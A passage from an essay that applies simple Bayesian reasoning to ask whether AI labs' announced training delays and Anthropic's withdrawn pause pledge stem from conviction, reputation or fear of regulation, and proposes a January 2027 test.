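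Suppose that sincere conviction would lead a lab to announce such a delay 60 per cent of the time, and that concern for reputation or fear of regulation would each do so 40 per cent of the time. Someone who initially thought the three motives equally likely should then put conviction at 43 per cent and the others at 29 per cent each. Five independent acts of this kind would raise conviction to 79 per cent. The acts of 2026 are far from independent, because only two companies took them, within a few months and in response to related accidents. Leaders can also hold all three motives at once, so it makes more sense to ask how much each contributes.

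Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge is hard to explain by concern for reputation alone. A lab that cared only about appearances would have kept the promise, which required nothing until it came due, and then interpreted its tests leniently. Withdrawing it publicly suggests some honesty, although a company preparing to sell shares may also have feared being sued over a promise it did not expect to keep. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei claims that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, but says that at other times it does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

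The public record is also a biased sample, because it includes only decisions that a lab announced or somebody leaked. A lab acting from conviction might postpone a run without telling anyone, and a lab that cut its monitoring team would keep that quiet too. The cases also provide little evidence about Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

January 2027 will be a better test of whether conviction or reputation motivates Anthropic. If a rival releases a stronger model while Anthropic still thinks its own safeguards are inadequate, Anthropic would lose customers and a possible place at the front by extending the delay. Conviction would explain that choice better than reputation. If Anthropic starts on schedule and publishes nothing about what improved, outsiders will know only that it waited six weeks. OpenAI faces a similar test each time it updates its loss figures, because they will be most useful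 to others when they show the company falling behind or approaching a limit it has proposed.
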